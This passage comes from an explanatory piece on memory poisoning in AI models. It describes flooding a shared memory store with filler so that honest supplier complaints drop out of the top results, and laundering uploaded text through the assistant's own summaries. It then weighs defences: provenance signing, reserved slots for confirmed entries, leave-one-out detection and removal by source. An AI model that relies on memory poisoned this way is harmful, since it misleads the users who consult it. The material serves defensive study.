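Summaries can also bypass the label. If the assistant condenses the manual into a paragraph and saves it, the paragraph looks like the assistant's own work. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that, without provenance, such a "laundered" summary is indistinguishable from an honest one, because it is a faithful summary of what the model read. Its solution is to sign each entry cryptographically and record which earlier entries it came from, so a summary could inherit the lowest trust level among its sources.

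Giving each user a separate store would go further and stop one person's uploads from affecting anyone else, but the new colleague would start with no supplier history. Lin and colleagues describe systems between fully shared and fully separate stores, including one that tracks which users and agents may access which memories and another that makes a further check when a private entry moves into shared memory.

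The team could also reserve some slots for entries that someone has confirmed. Unconfirmed text could not take those slots, however much of it there was, so the confirmed complaints would compete for them only with other confirmed entries. But someone would have to review the entries, and a quality manager who writes several notes a day may have a long backlog awaiting review, with a newcomer's notes waiting behind it. If a flood added 180 new entries to the same queue, the reviewers could have to deal with those too. Confirmed entries can also go out of date, so a note praising the supplier's punctuality might keep its reserved slot long after deliveries had got worse.

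### Undoing a flood

If a flood has only displaced honest entries, removing the filler restores them to their slots, and the average number of complaints in the top ten returns to three.

Finding all the filler is the hard part. One method that Ahad and colleagues tested removes one entry at a time and reruns the task to see whether the harm disappears. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The method would fail against a flood, because another filler entry would take the removed one's place. In the equal-competitor example, removing one of 180 filler entries raises the average number of honest entries fetched from 1 to only 1.005.

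The team therefore has to remove entries by source or by upload, which requires records made when each entry was written. For every memory, Bhardwaj's system stores the writer, the channel, the writer's trust score at the time and a history of later changes, so an operator can isolate everything one agent wrote. Before deleting anything, the team could hide a suspect batch, repeat the question about late deliveries and compare the answers. This takes only a few tests when there are few sources, but the team may have to try many combinations of sources if the attacker used Sybil identities.

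Deleting the filler is less effective if it has already influenced other entries. The assistant may have saved a summary that describes the supplier's deliveries as routine, or kept its own mistaken answer to the new colleague, and deleting the manual would remove neither. Lin and colleagues mention Zep Agent Skills, a system that handles a related problem by linking each stored skill to the task records behind it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the skill from search until the skill is repaired. The same approach could withdraw every summary that relied on the manual. A-MemGuard's saved lessons would need similar links, or the assistant might go on treating an honest complaint as a mistake.

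Removing everything from one source can also do damage. The supplier's manual may contain the only copy of the warranty terms. If an attacker used a colleague's account, deleting all of its entries would remove years of honest notes along with the filler. Deleting only the entries made after the break-in would save most of those notes, if the team can work out when it happened, but a newcomer whose account was compromised in the first week might still lose everything they had written.
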